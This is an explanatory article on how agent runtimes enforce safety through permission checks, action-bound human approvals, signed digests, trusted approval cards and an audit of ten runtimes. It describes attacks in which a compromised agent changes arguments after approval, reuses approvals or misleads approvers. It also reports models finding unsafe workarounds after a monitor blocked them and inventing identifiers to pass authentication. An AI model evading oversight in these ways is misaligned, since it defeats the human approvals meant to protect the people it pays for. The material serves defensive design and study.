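# Safety Properties of Agent Runtimes: Approvals, Resumption, Credentials, Concurrency and Telemetry

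## What an agent runtime controls

An agent runtime is the software around a language model that keeps the model's state, receives the actions the model proposes and carries them out. The model only produces text. A separate model serving system accepts each request for output, schedules it on hardware and returns the result. When an AI agent "pays a bill", the model writes a tool call, a structured request to run a named function with given arguments, and the runtime runs that function. The call's effect is the change it makes outside the runtime, such as money leaving an account.

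An agent runtime is ordinary software that can block an action after the model proposes it and before it takes effect. Most of the safety guarantees a runtime can offer depend on what it does at that point.

For example, a company's accounts department might ask an agent to pay a supplier €200 for invoice 4417. The agent can read the invoice archive, look up suppliers and call `pay_supplier`, a function that instructs the company's bank to make payments.

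### Once round the loop

Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026), in *Agentao*, give the loop of an open-source runtime as pseudocode. The payment passes through it like this:

1. The runtime builds a context from the request, its saved state and the descriptions of the available tools. It sends this to the serving system, which returns the model's output.
2. The runtime parses the output. Text without a tool call is the final answer and ends the turn. Here the output contains a call to `pay_supplier` with a supplier number, the invoice number and the amount, and the runtime gives the call a stable identifier so that later records can refer to it.
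3. The runtime checks the call and reaches one of three decisions: allow, deny or prompt. To prompt is to ask for confirmation through the host, the application that embeds the runtime.
4. The runtime executes the calls that survived the check, and the bank receives its instruction.
5. The runtime cleans up the bank's reply, adds it to the context and updates its state. A saved copy of that state, a checkpoint, lets a paused or crashed run continue later.
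6. The model reads the reply and either proposes another call or reports that the invoice is paid. The loop stops after a fixed number of rounds in any case.

Agentao applies its permission rules in a fixed order. It refuses anything on a list of hard prohibitions, then anything that changes data while the run is in read-only mode, then anything that matches a deny rule for this run. It then checks the host's rules and the rules of the current permission mode, and the first match decides. If nothing matches, it prompts before running tools flagged "requires confirmation" and allows the rest. Jin and colleagues call the procedure conservative, and the runtime does refuse malformed calls and unknown tools. But if someone registered `pay_supplier` without the flag and no rule matched it, the published procedure would allow the payment without a prompt.

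Validating the format of a tool call does not establish that the call is permitted. *Authorization you build*, a set of lecture slides from UT Austin, separates the questions a check has to answer. For a call to pay invoice 4417, these are whether the call has all its fields, whether the invoice and supplier exist, whether this agent may pay this supplier, and whether a person accepted exactly this payment. Only the last two concern permission.

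### Safety, liveness and what a monitor can enforce

In computer science, a safety property is a requirement that some specified bad event never occurs, such as "The company never pays more than €200 against invoice 4417." A second €200 payment would violate this property at a definite moment, and nothing that happened later could undo the violation. A liveness property is a requirement that something good eventually happens, for instance that the supplier gets the money. A delay of any finite length doesn't violate it, because the money could still arrive later.

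Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, uses the formal definition that Alpern and Schneider published in 1987. Let a run x be an endless sequence of actions, and let a policy P be the set of runs it permits. P is a safety property if every forbidden run has a finite beginning that no continuation can rescue:

for every x ∉ P there is an n such that, for every continuation y, (the first n actions of x, then y) ∉ P.

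A model's measured tendency is different from a control that the runtime enforces. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) reports tests of whether models act on forged claims. Some, including Gemini-2.5-Pro and Claude-Sonnet-4-6, held back after detecting the forgery. Others went ahead, and in 25 of the 509 executions in a fully logged re-run, the same response stated that the claim was forged. Newer models may well do better, but their scores would still be rates over a set of test prompts, and a low rate of wrong payments does not rule out a wrong payment in a particular case.

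A monitor that can stop execution offers a firmer guarantee, under certain conditions. Ray models the runtime's check as a gate that uses the effects so far to decide whether to allow, block or replace the next proposed action. The gate is *sound* if no sequence of proposals can get a bad event past it, and *transparent* if it leaves fully compliant sequences unchanged. Soundness alone is trivial to achieve, since a gate can prevent every overpayment by blocking all payments.

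Ray proves that a gate can be both sound and transparent exactly when the policy is a safety property and the gate can determine from the history whether the next step keeps the run acceptable. The policy must be a safety property because the gate decides each step from a finite history. If it were not a safety property, some forbidden run would look acceptable at every finite point, and a transparent gate would have to allow every step of it.

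One of Ray's counterexamples is "every pay is eventually followed by a confirm." The gate cannot retract a payment once the money has left, and blocking it beforehand would also block runs in which the confirmation would have come. Adding a deadline does not help much. "The supplier has the money by Friday" is a safety property, because anyone can check on Saturday whether it failed, but a gate that controls only the agent's actions cannot make the bank transfer the money in time.

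A spending cap, by contrast, is easy to enforce. The gate keeps a running total for each recipient and day, and allows a transfer only if the total plus the new amount stays within the cap. With a cap of €500 and €350 already paid, it blocks the €200 transfer. Checking that an invoice is genuine is harder because arithmetic isn't enough. The check needs a classifier or another language model, which will sometimes miss a forgery, so the guarantee is only statistical.

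Refusing a call also changes what the agent does next. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) describes measurements in which models found other unsafe routes after a monitor blocked the direct one, and made up user identifiers to get past authentication checks. According to the survey, runtime monitors give guarantees over one step or a short horizon, and no current system reliably connects the safety of single actions to the safety of whole tasks at scale.

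### Four ideas from computer security

**Complete mediation** means that every action of the relevant kind goes through the check. If the agent can also contact the bank's interface from a command line, even a flawless rule on `pay_supplier` leaves payments made that way unchecked.

**Least privilege** means that a component holds only the authority its task needs. For invoice 4417, that is authority to make one €200 payment to one known supplier. A credential broker can keep the bank password away from the agent. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* describes a similar case, in which an agent processing an approved invoice comes across a subscription renewal, infers that renewing supports its task, and attempts a payment that nobody has decided to make. If the agent's authority is limited to its task, the payment is refused or a person is asked about it.

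A **confused deputy**, Hardy's term, is a program that uses its own legitimate authority on behalf of somebody who has none. Suppose the PDF of invoice 4417 contains a line with a new bank account, written by someone who isn't allowed to make payments. The agent is allowed to, so if the runtime checks only whether the agent may call `pay_supplier`, that person gets the money.

**The gap between time of check and time of use** matters when the facts change in between. For example, the runtime verifies a supplier's account at 10:00, somebody edits the supplier record at 10:05, and the payment goes out at 10:10. The usual remedy is to repeat the check immediately before acting. A digest, which is a fixed-length hash of the approved action, helps detect the change.

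Agentao's published loop decides on all the calls in a round, and waits for any human confirmations, before it executes the first call. The gap between approving a payment and executing it can therefore last as long as the slowest confirmation takes.

### Where the check can sit

An enforcement point is the component that can still stop an action and decides whether it proceeds. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) claims that the enforcement point's location does not affect the security property, as long as every call with side effects passes through it and the policy stays outside the model's channel. That seems right, but the claim depends heavily on this condition, and the location greatly affects how hard the condition is to meet and whom the operator must trust to meet it.

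**Checks inside the agent's process** add the least overhead. *Governance at the Speed of Agents* (Siddique, 2026) describes Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, as of May 2026, as middleware that runs in the same process as the agent and takes less than 0.1 milliseconds per policy check. A check here reads the full arguments and can compare the €200 with the invoice. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* tested this placement against a mocked merchant system, using a fixed model output that proposed changing the payout account to an attacker's. The normal dispatch of LangChain, a widely used agent framework, applied the change. When a check against a list of verified accounts came first, the tool never ran. Because the model's output was fixed, the test doesn't measure how often models propose such changes.

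The operator must trust much of the program surrounding the checking code. Besides the checking code itself, *AGATE* (2026) lists the interception of tool calls, the delivery of genuine approvals, and the access controls on policy and stored state. Declaring the rest of the program untrusted does not remove those dependencies. Configuration mistakes are another risk. According to Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* (May 2026 version), the toolkit refuses an action when policy evaluation hits an error, but allows every action when nobody has loaded a policy.

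When the check runs **in a separate process**, the agent's own code can no longer tamper with it, provided the operating system keeps the two apart. The check may be a small proxy on the same machine or part of a sandbox. NVIDIA's *Security And Governance Model* describes OpenShell, a runtime layer that provides a sandbox, a policy engine and control over outgoing traffic on top of the kernel's own security and isolation features. The operator then has to trust the kernel, the isolation and whoever signs the policies.

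The data that a check in a separate process can read depends on the layer of the system where it runs. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) compares enforcement positions and points out that kernel monitoring observes nearly every action of the agent's processes but doesn't record the payload. For a bank transfer, it would record the connection to the bank but not the amount. A local proxy that handles the tool call can read the amount, but only for traffic that the sandbox forces through it.

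**At a remote gateway.** *Mandato* (2026) places a proxy between agents and their tool servers, which communicate over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. The agent connects to the proxy as if it were the tool server. The real servers accept sessions only from the proxy's cryptographic identity, so the agent cannot bypass it. One set of rules can then serve many agents. *Prompts Don't Protect* (2026) compares this with a database that enforces permissions on its own rows instead of relying on each application to enforce them.

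The operator must trust the gateway, its keys and the configuration of every server behind it. *Mandato* claims completeness for the design, and the claim looks sound, but only for the tools behind the proxy. According to Toyoda and colleagues, a gateway checks only the tool-server calls that pass through it. A payment script that runs locally with its own bank credentials would bypass the rule.

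**At the resource.** The last place is the bank or payment service itself. *ACLE-MCP* (2026) puts a gate directly before the protected function. The service provider controls the gate, which keeps it out of reach of an application that may be compromised. The gate finishes its validation before any side effect can begin. It applies to every caller, including a runtime whose own checks have failed, as long as no other path leads to the function. The operator must trust the provider and accept that it has limited information. A bank can check that a €200 transfer is well formed and that the customer has enough money, but not whether the company has already settled invoice 4417 some other way.

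Combining enforcement at several places means trusting more components. *AgentKernel* (2026), a design for an agent operating system, uses several layers of enforcement and acknowledges that its trusted base is large. That base includes distributed services, kernel modules, and language-model classifiers that help decide which actions go ahead.

### Microsoft's Agent Control Specification

On 2 June 2026, *Introducing Agent Control Specification* (Crumm, 2026) announced an open specification that separates policy decisions from their enforcement. The host pauses at fixed points in the loop and submits a snapshot, which is a structured description of the situation. The Agent Control Specification (ACS) software evaluates a policy against the snapshot and returns a verdict, which the host must apply. Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification* documentation (June 2026, public preview) defines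 eight interception points. The right-hand column applies them to the payment.

| Interception point | When the host calls ACS | What the policy can examine |
|---|---|---|
| `agent_startup` | before the session starts | the agent's configuration |
| `input` | after the request comes together | the request to pay invoice 4417 |
| `pre_model_call` | before the model receives the prompt | the prompt, including any text from the invoice |
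| `post_model_call` | after the model responds | the output that proposes the payment |
| `pre_tool_call` | before the tool runs | `pay_supplier`, the supplier and the €200 |
| `post_tool_call` | when the result is available | the bank's reply |
| `output` | before the final answer goes out | the message that the invoice is paid |
| `agent_shutdown` | before the session closes | a summary of the session |

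`pre_tool_call` is the last point at which the runtime can block a bank transfer. A refusal at `post_tool_call` can withhold the bank's reply from the model, but the transfer has already happened.

The June documentation lists five verdicts. *Allow* lets the payment proceed, and *warn* also lets it proceed but records a warning. *Deny* requires the host to block the payment. *Escalate* requires the host to ask for approval, or to refuse the payment if it has nobody to ask. *Transform* returns altered arguments for the host to use instead of the originals.

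Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification (ACS)*, the technical description of version 0.3.1-beta, describes the software as stateless, deterministic and fail-closed, which means that an error in its own operation produces a denial. Because ACS is stateless, the host must include what the company has already paid today in the snapshot so that the policy can apply the €500 daily cap. If the host supplies yesterday's total, ACS will correctly apply its rule to the wrong number and return *allow*. Determinism is also limited, because when a policy uses the output of a classifier or a language model, the verdict is repeatable only if that output is.

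ACS therefore depends on the host for enforcement. It can evaluate only the calls that the host submits, and it cannot force the host to apply its decisions.

### What Agentao assumes and leaves out

For Agentao, Jin and colleagues explicitly trust the host application and the enforcement code, and assume that the operating system, file permissions and process isolation work as documented. They do not trust tool outputs, outside content, the model's plans, or plugins' and tool servers' descriptions of themselves. They also do not treat natural-language instructions as a security boundary.

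Agentao's threat model treats the language model as unreliable rather than malicious. The language model may misread a policy, overgeneralise, or follow instructions hidden in a document. One that persistently searched for an unguarded route to the bank would be harder to defend against than the kind Agentao was designed to handle.

Their non-goals include proving that unsafe behaviour cannot occur and defending against a fully compromised host, kernel or operating-system account. They also exclude attacks during training and general resistance to jailbreaks. They publish three case studies but no measurements, so the accuracy and overhead of the permission checks remain unknown. They cannot guarantee that an outside service behaves correctly once the runtime has authorised a request. For invoice 4417, the runtime can make sure that it sends the bank one permitted instruction for €200, but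 it cannot control what the bank does with that instruction.

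## Binding an approval to one exact action

When a runtime stops before `pay_supplier` and asks a person to confirm, a "yes" could approve the agent's whole session, any use of the tool, or only a payment of €200 for invoice 4417 into one particular bank account. An action-bound approval is valid only for one exactly specified action, like that payment.

Banks faced the same problem earlier. European rules for remote payments require the code that confirms a payment to depend on the amount and the payee, and to become invalid if either changes. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) applies the same idea to agents. By its criterion, an approval is worth something only if it names exactly the action that then runs and an attacker who has taken over the agent cannot generate it.

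### From a tool call to a digest

The runtime first puts the tool call into a standard form. A model might write the amount as "200" or as "200.00 EUR", and might add a paragraph on why the payment is urgent. *Faramesh* (2026), a design for a control layer between agents and their tools, extracts the fields that affect execution and discards the model's explanation and reasoning. It then applies the tool's schema (the list of permitted fields and their types), fills in defaults, enforces a fixed vocabulary and puts the fields in a fixed order.

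The standard form should include any default values the tool fills in. If the call omits the currency and the tool defaults to euros, the standard form should contain "EUR". Otherwise somebody could change the tool's default after the approval, and the payment would change while its approved description stayed the same.

Kodathala and colleagues built a reference gateway called Agent Step-Up (ASU). It rejects any argument that the schema doesn't list, accepts at most one amount and one currency per call, and never adds amounts together. A payment therefore can't include a second, negative amount that makes the total look small.

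Too little normalisation lets harmless differences in spelling invalidate good approvals, but too much is worse because two different actions can end up with the same description. For example, ASU reduces web addresses to scheme, host, port and path, which drops any query. That is safe only if the gateway also sends the reduced address, which is one reason to execute the stored standard form rather than the agent's original call.

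The runtime then has to write the standard form as one exact sequence of bytes. JSON, the usual text format for tool calls, allows the same data to be written in many ways. AegisAgent's *ADR-0003* (2026) explains that key order, whitespace, number formatting and Unicode escaping all vary between programs. AegisAgent, a small open-source project, needs identical bytes from four implementations, in Python, Go, TypeScript and Rust. RFC 8785, a published standard, settles these choices for JSON. It sorts the keys, removes optional whitespace and prescribes one way to write each number.

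The first line below is the payment in this form. The second changes €200 to €2,000, and the third changes the account.

```
{"account":"ACCT-A","amount_cents":20000,"currency":"EUR","invoice":"4417","tool":"pay_supplier"}
{"account":"ACCT-A","amount_cents":200000,"currency":"EUR","invoice":"4417","tool":"pay_supplier"}
{"account":"ACCT-B","amount_cents":20000,"currency":"EUR","invoice":"4417","tool":"pay_supplier"}
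```

Finally the runtime hashes the bytes. With Δ for the standard form and JCS for the RFC 8785 encoding, ASU computes

h = SHA-256(JCS(Δ)).

SHA-256 turns an input of any length into a 256-bit digest, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same digest. The extra zero in the second line and the different letter in the third each produce a new digest, so an approval for the first line's digest doesn't match either of the other payments.

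### From a digest to an execution

A second payment of €200 for invoice 4417 to the same account would have the same digest as the first, so the runtime needs to store more than the digest to tell them apart. It records the principal (the person or account the agent acts for), the session in which the request arose, an expiry time and a nonce, which is a random value used only once. The example in UT Austin's slides names the authenticated approver, expires after 15 minutes and has a nonce of 16 random bytes.

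If an approval isn't tied to a session, one left over from Monday could authorise a payment on Tuesday. *Approval Laundering* (2026), a study of coding agents, calls this reuse across sessions "temporal laundering". It describes IntentCap, an earlier proposal that names the holder of each approval and reportedly blocks misuse when one agent hands work to another. IntentCap's evaluation doesn't report a test of reuse in a later session.

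The runtime keeps the complete action as well as its digest. In *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), a design for business software, the runtime saves a snapshot containing the tool's name, its parameters, the records they refer to and a risk assessment. The agent can work on other tasks while the request is pending. Once somebody approves it, the runtime resumes from the snapshot, so nothing the agent wrote in the meantime can change the parameters.

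The runtime then has to record the approver's decision against the digest, and should stop the action if recording fails. TYPO3's *ADR-132* (9 August 2026) describes a runtime where the function that recorded approvals caught every error, logged a warning and let execution continue, so a destructive tool call could run with no record of who had approved it. It also reports that one part of the interface checked the digest of what the reviewer had seen, while another, the Tool Playground, didn't return a digest. A binding check has to cover every route to approval, just as complete mediation requires for permission checks.

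Immediately before execution, the runtime recomputes the digest, compares it with the approved one and checks the expiry time. It then consumes the approval. This must be an atomic step, which means that no other process can intervene between reading the approval's status and changing it. If two workers could both read "approved" before either wrote "consumed", the supplier would receive €400. (Even an atomic step leaves open what happens if the runtime crashes just afterwards, or if somebody restores an older copy of its state.)

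The last step is to execute the stored action. Someone who can write to the runtime's database may still be able to replace both the action and its digest, and the comparison would then succeed. A signature from the approver's device prevents this, because the attacker cannot sign the new digest.

None of these steps shows that the payment is still a good idea when it goes out, because circumstances can change without changing the digest.

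### How much a single approval covers

Many products let people approve more than one call at a time. The options differ greatly in what they let through afterwards.

| The approval covers | Example | What else then runs without a question |
|---|---|---|
| a session | "yes" to the agent's work this afternoon | every tool call in the session |
| a tool | "always allow `pay_supplier`" | any amount to any supplier |
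| an argument pattern | up to €200 to this supplier, five times | other payments within those limits |
| one exact call | €200 for invoice 4417 to one account | nothing |

"Always allow" usually applies to a whole tool. In GitLab's *Agent tool governance*, administrators set each tool to Always Allow, Always Ask or Always Deny, and a tool set to Always Allow runs without prompting the user. OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop*, the April 2026 guide to the TypeScript version of its Agents SDK, describes both a one-call approval and an `alwaysApprove` option that covers the same tool for the rest of the run. The SDK stores this choice in the run's state, so it still applies after the application saves the run to disk and reloads it. Someone who picks `alwaysApprove` for invoice 4417 has also approved every later `pay_supplier` call in the run.

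AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* (June 2026) accepts standing grants for routine operations but advises tying each grant to a specific command, parameter shape or resource. Operators should be able to audit and revoke these grants, and higher-risk operations should either be ineligible for them or need reconfirmation at set intervals. AWS advises against wildcard grants, which approve every operation of a type regardless of its parameters, because they remove human oversight from the whole type.

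ASU's gateway builds each grant as an argument pattern from an approved call. It fixes every argument at its approved value, except for fields that the grant explicitly frees within a bound. A grant can free only amounts, up to a cap, and free-text fields, up to a length limit, never a recipient, account, path or web address. Each grant applies to one tool in one session and has an expiry time, a maximum number of uses and a maximum total.

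Whether such grants help depends on how carefully people issue them. Kodathala and colleagues simulated an attack that used a grant for status emails to reach a new recipient. When the simulated approver read the main fields but sometimes missed a change, offering grants reduced the attack's success rate from 20% to zero. When the approver accepted 30% of requests unread, offering grants raised the rate from 30% to 70%, because approving a grant unread also approved its later uses. The error rates are assumptions, so the direction of the effect is more informative than its size.

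### Microsoft's ADR 0030

An architecture decision record (ADR) is a short document that records a software project's design choice and the reasons for it. ADR 0030 specifies an action-bound approval protocol for Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit. Help Net Security's *Microsoft releases open-source toolkit to govern autonomous AI agents* (2026) reported the toolkit's release in April. Kodathala and colleagues say ADR 0030 was accepted on 11 June 2026. Microsoft's index, *Architecture Decision Records*, ended at ADR-0029 on 7 June. It uses the status "accepted" for decisions already in the software.

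The protocol follows most of the steps above. It hashes a description of the action under RFC 8785, refuses the action if validation fails, consumes the approval at execution, and writes each event to a log where every entry contains the previous entry's hash. It also doesn't allow a language model's output to replace a required human approval.

Kodathala and colleagues ran their attacks against commit 47abed7 of the code, which they call the strongest third-party design they tested. When they changed the arguments after approval, the software refused with the error `action_digest_mismatch`. Adding a decoy field also changed the digest. A model's advisory opinion didn't satisfy the human approval stage, and each approval worked only once.

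The project documents that it writes floating-point numbers, the usual computer format for decimals, in Python's notation instead of the one in RFC 8785. Python writes the number 200.0 as `200.0`, while RFC 8785 requires `200`. A checker in another language would therefore compute a different digest for the same €200 payment and reject a valid approval. Kodathala and colleagues tried five sample numbers, and three had this problem. The mismatch blocks valid payments but cannot let a wrong one through. Storing amounts as whole cents avoids it, and Google's Agent Payments Protocol also represents an amount as a single integer.

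ADR 0030 doesn't claim to limit the number of requests either. The module allowed 50 pending requests and left any limit to the host application. The host also decides where the approval takes place and what the approver sees. The protocol doesn't require the approver to sign the action.

### How ASU handles the payment

ASU adds that signature. The gateway holds the credentials for executing actions and runs on a separate machine that the agent can reach only by sending it requests. The approver has a passkey on a phone. A passkey is a pair of cryptographic keys. The phone keeps the private key and signs with it, and anyone with the public key can verify the signature.

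For invoice 4417, the exchange goes as follows:

1. The agent sends the `pay_supplier` call to the gateway, which computes Δ and h. The description includes the principal, the session, the agent and the issue and expiry times, so the digest covers those too.
2. The gateway's policy allows the call, denies it or demands an approval. In the last case the gateway stores the request and gives the agent only an identifier.
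3. The approver opens the gateway's page on the phone. The page displays the payment as the gateway generated it from Δ and asks the passkey to sign a challenge.
4. The gateway verifies the signature and keeps it as a receipt.
5. The agent asks again, using the identifier. The gateway changes the approval's status from approved to consumed in one atomic step and executes the stored payment. If the agent has sent new arguments with a different digest, the gateway reports a mismatch and executes nothing.

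The challenge is itself a hash:

c = SHA-256(JCS({tag, digest: h, approval_id, nonce, grant_digest})).

The tag is a fixed label for this kind of message, and the last field is empty unless the approver also issues a standing grant. The encoding includes the field names and boundaries. If the gateway just joined the values, an identifier "12" followed by a nonce "3" would give the same text as "1" followed by "23", and one signature might be valid for two requests.

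ASU can also leave execution to the payment service. In that mode, the gateway issues a short-lived signed token containing the digest, the token's intended recipient, an expiry time and a unique identifier. The payment service makes the last check by verifying the token, which it accepts only once.

The computation takes little time. On a laptop, the gateway took a median of 3.5 milliseconds to process a call that needed approval and 3.4 milliseconds to verify the passkey's signature. Neither figure includes network delay or the time a person takes to decide.

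### What the proofs cover

Kodathala and colleagues analysed the protocol with Tamarin. This program takes a mathematical model of a protocol and either proves a stated property, called a lemma, or finds an attack that violates it. The proofs hold for any number of sessions. In the model, the agent is the attacker. It chooses every tool call, writes every explanation, reads everything the gateway returns and can send the gateway any message.

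The main results rest on three hypotheses:

- **H1:** the approver decides from the gateway's description of the action and not from the agent's explanation.
- **H2:** only the owner of the device can register the first passkey for an account.
- **H3:** the page that the approver sees matches the challenge that the phone signs.

H3 is a substantive assumption because the phone's authenticator signs the challenge without displaying it. Different properties need different hypotheses:

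| Property of ASU | Hypotheses |
|---|---|
| If an action executes, the approver approved that action beforehand | H1, H2, H3 |
| If an action executes, the approver's device signed its digest | H2 |
| One approval leads to at most one execution | none |
| An outsider with the public key accepts only what the device signed | H2 |
| What the outsider accepts, the approver really approved | H1, H2, H3 |
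| A payment under a grant stays within the approved tool, recipient and amount | H1, H2, H3 |
| A grant works no more often than it permits | none |

All 53 lemmas gave the expected verdict, but not all of them are proofs that ASU is secure. Some cover deliberately weaker designs or ASU with a hypothesis removed, and for these the expected verdict was often an attack. Without H1, the agent describes a payment of 500 to an attacker as a payment of 5 to a known person, and the approver agrees. The device still signs the true digest, so the signature is valid even though the approver misunderstood the payment. Without H2, the agent registers its own passkey for an account that has none and approves its own calls. Without H3, the page displays one payment and obtains a signature for another.

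The weaker designs help show what each part of the mechanism does. An approval that names only the session can still be single-use, but it fails both lemmas on binding. When the researchers removed the step that consumes the approval, only the single-use lemma failed. When they replaced the passkey with a secret key shared between the approver and the gateway, binding held, but an outsider could no longer tell which of them had produced the approval.

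The proofs apply only to the model, so a mistake in ASU's roughly 5,600 lines of Python could still break a proven property. The model assumes that SHA-256 has no collisions and omits expiry times, so no lemma shows that the gateway rejects an expired approval. It also omits the free text that a grant permits. Like any gateway, ASU protects only the payments that pass through it.

Kodathala and colleagues also ran 27,108 scripted trials in which a fully compromised agent attacked several approval designs, while a mock ledger recorded what executed. Four attacks succeeded every time against approvals that covered a run or session: changing the arguments after approval, reusing an approval that had already been used, extending a grant to a new recipient, and redirecting a file link after approval. None of the four succeeded against ASU. The researchers expected this, since an approval that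 isn't tied to a specific action can always be used for another one. The trials therefore confirm that the software behaves as designed, but don't estimate how often real attackers would succeed.

Showing the confirmation on a separate phone made no measurable difference. A confirmation that trusted code displayed on the agent's own machine did as well as ASU in 137 of 140 comparisons, and the other three differed because of grants. But no trial compromised that machine's display, which is when a separate phone should help.

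### Ten runtimes in October 2026

The same researchers audited ten agent runtimes to find out what a developer gets by switching on the built-in approval step. For nine of them, they wrote a test program and ran it with a stub in place of a language model, so the results don't depend on any model's behaviour. For the tenth, OpenClaw, they only read the released code. The audit has twelve rows because CrewAI and AutoGen have two each, one for a general way to ask for human input and one for a dedicated approval gate. It leaves out three widely used proprietary coding agents, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Cursor, because the researchers wrote test procedures for them but didn't run the tests.

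To assess binding, the audit considers two parties who might change an action after it is approved, one who can call the runtime's documented function for resuming a paused run and one who can write to the database or file where the runtime stores its state. A runtime passes if neither can change what executes, is rated partial if only the second can, and fails if the first can. Edits by the approver don't count against the runtime.

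To test single use, the researchers presented a used approval again for the same call, tried it on a different call, and restored an earlier state of the run before repeating the approved action. In the table, "within run state" means an approval works only once unless someone restores an earlier state of the run. An asterisk marks a judgment based on source code or documentation.

| Runtime | Version | Binding | Single use |
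|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK | 0.23.1 | pass | within run state |
| LangGraph | 1.2.15 | fail | within run state |
| Google ADK | 2.12.0 | partial | within run state |
| Agno | 3.1.3 | fail | within run state |
| Pydantic AI | 2.56.0 | fail | within run state |
| CrewAI, general human input | 1.15.27 | not applicable* | not applicable* |
| CrewAI, approval gate | 1.15.27 | fail (low severity) | pass |
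| AutoGen, general human input | 0.7.5 | not applicable* | not applicable* |
| AutoGen, approval gate for code | 0.7.5 | pass | pass |
| smolagents | 1.26.0 | no approval step | no approval step |
| MCP Python SDK | 2.3.0 | pass | not applicable* |
| OpenClaw | 2026.10.3 | partial* | partial* |

Of the eight rows with a measured result for binding, three pass, one partially passes and four fail. The OpenAI SDK ties each call's identifier to one standard form of its arguments and rejects a resumed run whose arguments differ. AutoGen's gate executes exactly the code the approver accepted. Google's ADK rejected all five mismatched confirmations in testing, but it doesn't detect a change made directly in its session store.

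The failures occur because the runtimes don't ensure that the call they execute is the one that was approved. When a run resumes, LangGraph and Agno execute whatever arguments the saved state contains, without comparing them with the approved ones. Pydantic AI takes the arguments from a message history that the caller supplies. In CrewAI, after one piece of code approves a call, a later one can still alter it. An approver could accept a €200 payment for invoice 4417, and the bank could then receive an instruction to pay €2,000.

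This matters less if only a well-protected service inside the company can resume a run, because an attacker would have to break into that service first. Kodathala and colleagues accept that developers can close several of the gaps by resuming runs only from a trusted service and storing each approval with its own nonce.

The MCP kit passes because the tool server keeps the arguments, so the client that displays the approval question cannot change them. But the question does not have to identify the action. In a separate test, payments of 10 to one account and 10,000 to another produced identical approval requests, and both went through after the approver accepted. The audit also didn't test whether standing grants stay within their scope, so the OpenAI SDK's pass doesn't cover its `alwaysApprove` option.

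The single-use test was passed outright only by the CrewAI and AutoGen gates, which request approval again for every call. In the five rows marked "within run state", the approval has no nonce or expiry time of its own, and its use is recorded only in state that a rollback overwrites.

All these runtimes are under active development, and results can change from one release to the next, so each result applies only to the version in the table. An earlier study, *Loopjacking*, reported that Agno versions 2.5.6 to 3.0.9 allowed changes after approval. Kodathala and colleagues repeated their test on 3.0.9, 3.0.10 and 3.1.3, the latest release they measured, and found the problem in all three. Version 3.1.3 did fix a related fault, in which reusing an approval made the same call execute twice.

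The audit covered four more properties. Seven rows had a measurable result for request flooding, and none limited pending approvals. The researchers marked every runtime with an in-process approval step as failing on independence from the agent. They inferred these failures from their threat model, in which the attacker controls the process where the approval code runs, and left them out of the counts. All the results on how runtimes display requests and whether outsiders can verify approvals are judgments based on source code and documentation. The full audit has 32 cells based on such judgments, including OpenClaw's entire row.

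By that reading, none of the runtimes produces a signed approval record that a third party could check. They store an approval as an unsigned true-or-false value or a flag in the run's state. If the company and its bank later disagree about who authorised €2,000, the company can offer only a database entry that it could have edited. *EP Authorization Receipts* (2026), an Internet-Draft from August, proposes a standard receipt for a person's advance approval of one exact action. It argues that existing standards certify other things, such as the identity of a program or the trustworthiness of the machine it runs on. Internet-Drafts are working documents, not standards. ADR 0030, the strongest third-party design in Kodathala and colleagues' tests, doesn't yet include an approver's signature, which such a receipt could carry.

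## What the approver sees

A person who approves a payment reads a description of it, not its digest. Suppose the agent reads a forged copy of invoice 4417 and calls `pay_supplier` with the forger's account, ACCT-B, instead of the supplier's, ACCT-A. It then asks for approval to pay the supplier €200. The approver agrees, the digest matches, and the runtime executes exactly the stored call, as the binding is designed to ensure, so the money goes to the forger.

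Trusted rendering addresses this problem. Code outside the agent's control uses the stored call to generate the approval card, which is the text on the approver's screen.

### Two cards for invoice 4417

If the agent writes the card, the approver sees something like this:

```
APPROVAL REQUEST
Paying the supplier €200 for invoice 4417, as you asked.
```

In the layout that Kodathala and colleagues use for their ASU gateway, the same call looks roughly like this:

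```
PAY EUR 200.00 to "ACCT-B"                    [pay_supplier]
Risk notes
  First payment to "ACCT-B"
Arguments (names chosen by the agent)
  arg.account        "ACCT-B"   [type: account]
  arg.amount_cents   20000      [type: amount]
  arg.currency       "EUR"      [type: currency]
  arg.invoice        "4417"     [type: text]
Agent's explanation (UNVERIFIED, may be false)
  Paying the supplier €200 for invoice 4417, as you asked.
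```

The generated card gives the approver a chance to stop the payment but doesn't guarantee that they will. The original request contained no account number, and few people know a supplier's account number by heart, so the note about a first payment may be the most useful line. A supplier's name would be easier to check, as long as trusted code looks it up from the account. The sample card in version 0.2.0 of Google's Agent Payments Protocol shows a name that the merchant chose, but the protocol matches payments on a separate identifier, so two different payees can look the same.

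ASU's cards follow six rules:

- The title lists every recipient, account, file path and web address in the call. For an email, that includes anyone on blind copy.
- Values appear with their types, and text appears in quotation marks, so the value true and the text "true" look different. Two different actions must never produce the same card.
- Hidden characters become visible. A run of blank characters could push the important part of a value off the screen, so the card replaces it with a marker and a count. It also cuts long values short, adds a risk note and lets the approver expand them.
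- Argument names stay in a separate part of the card, behind the prefix `arg.`. Otherwise an agent could name an argument "Verified recipient" and make it look like one of the gateway's own labels.
- A warning appears when a command has program code written into it.
- The agent's explanation starts out collapsed, under a label that marks it as untrusted.

Deployed software varies a lot in what it shows the approver. In tests of version 2.3.0 of the MCP Python kit, a tool server's message containing hundreds of invisible characters reached the client unchanged. Text that imitated trusted labels also got through, while the tool paid a different account. OpenClaw 2026.10.3 makes invisible characters visible and limits the length of its card, according to the researchers' reading of its code. An August 2026 version of Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns* advises developers to show users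 all the arguments. But its sample code sets the amount to 0, with a comment that the real value would come from elsewhere. The sample card displays that amount as its heading, so a developer who copied the code without finishing it would be asking people to approve payments of $0.

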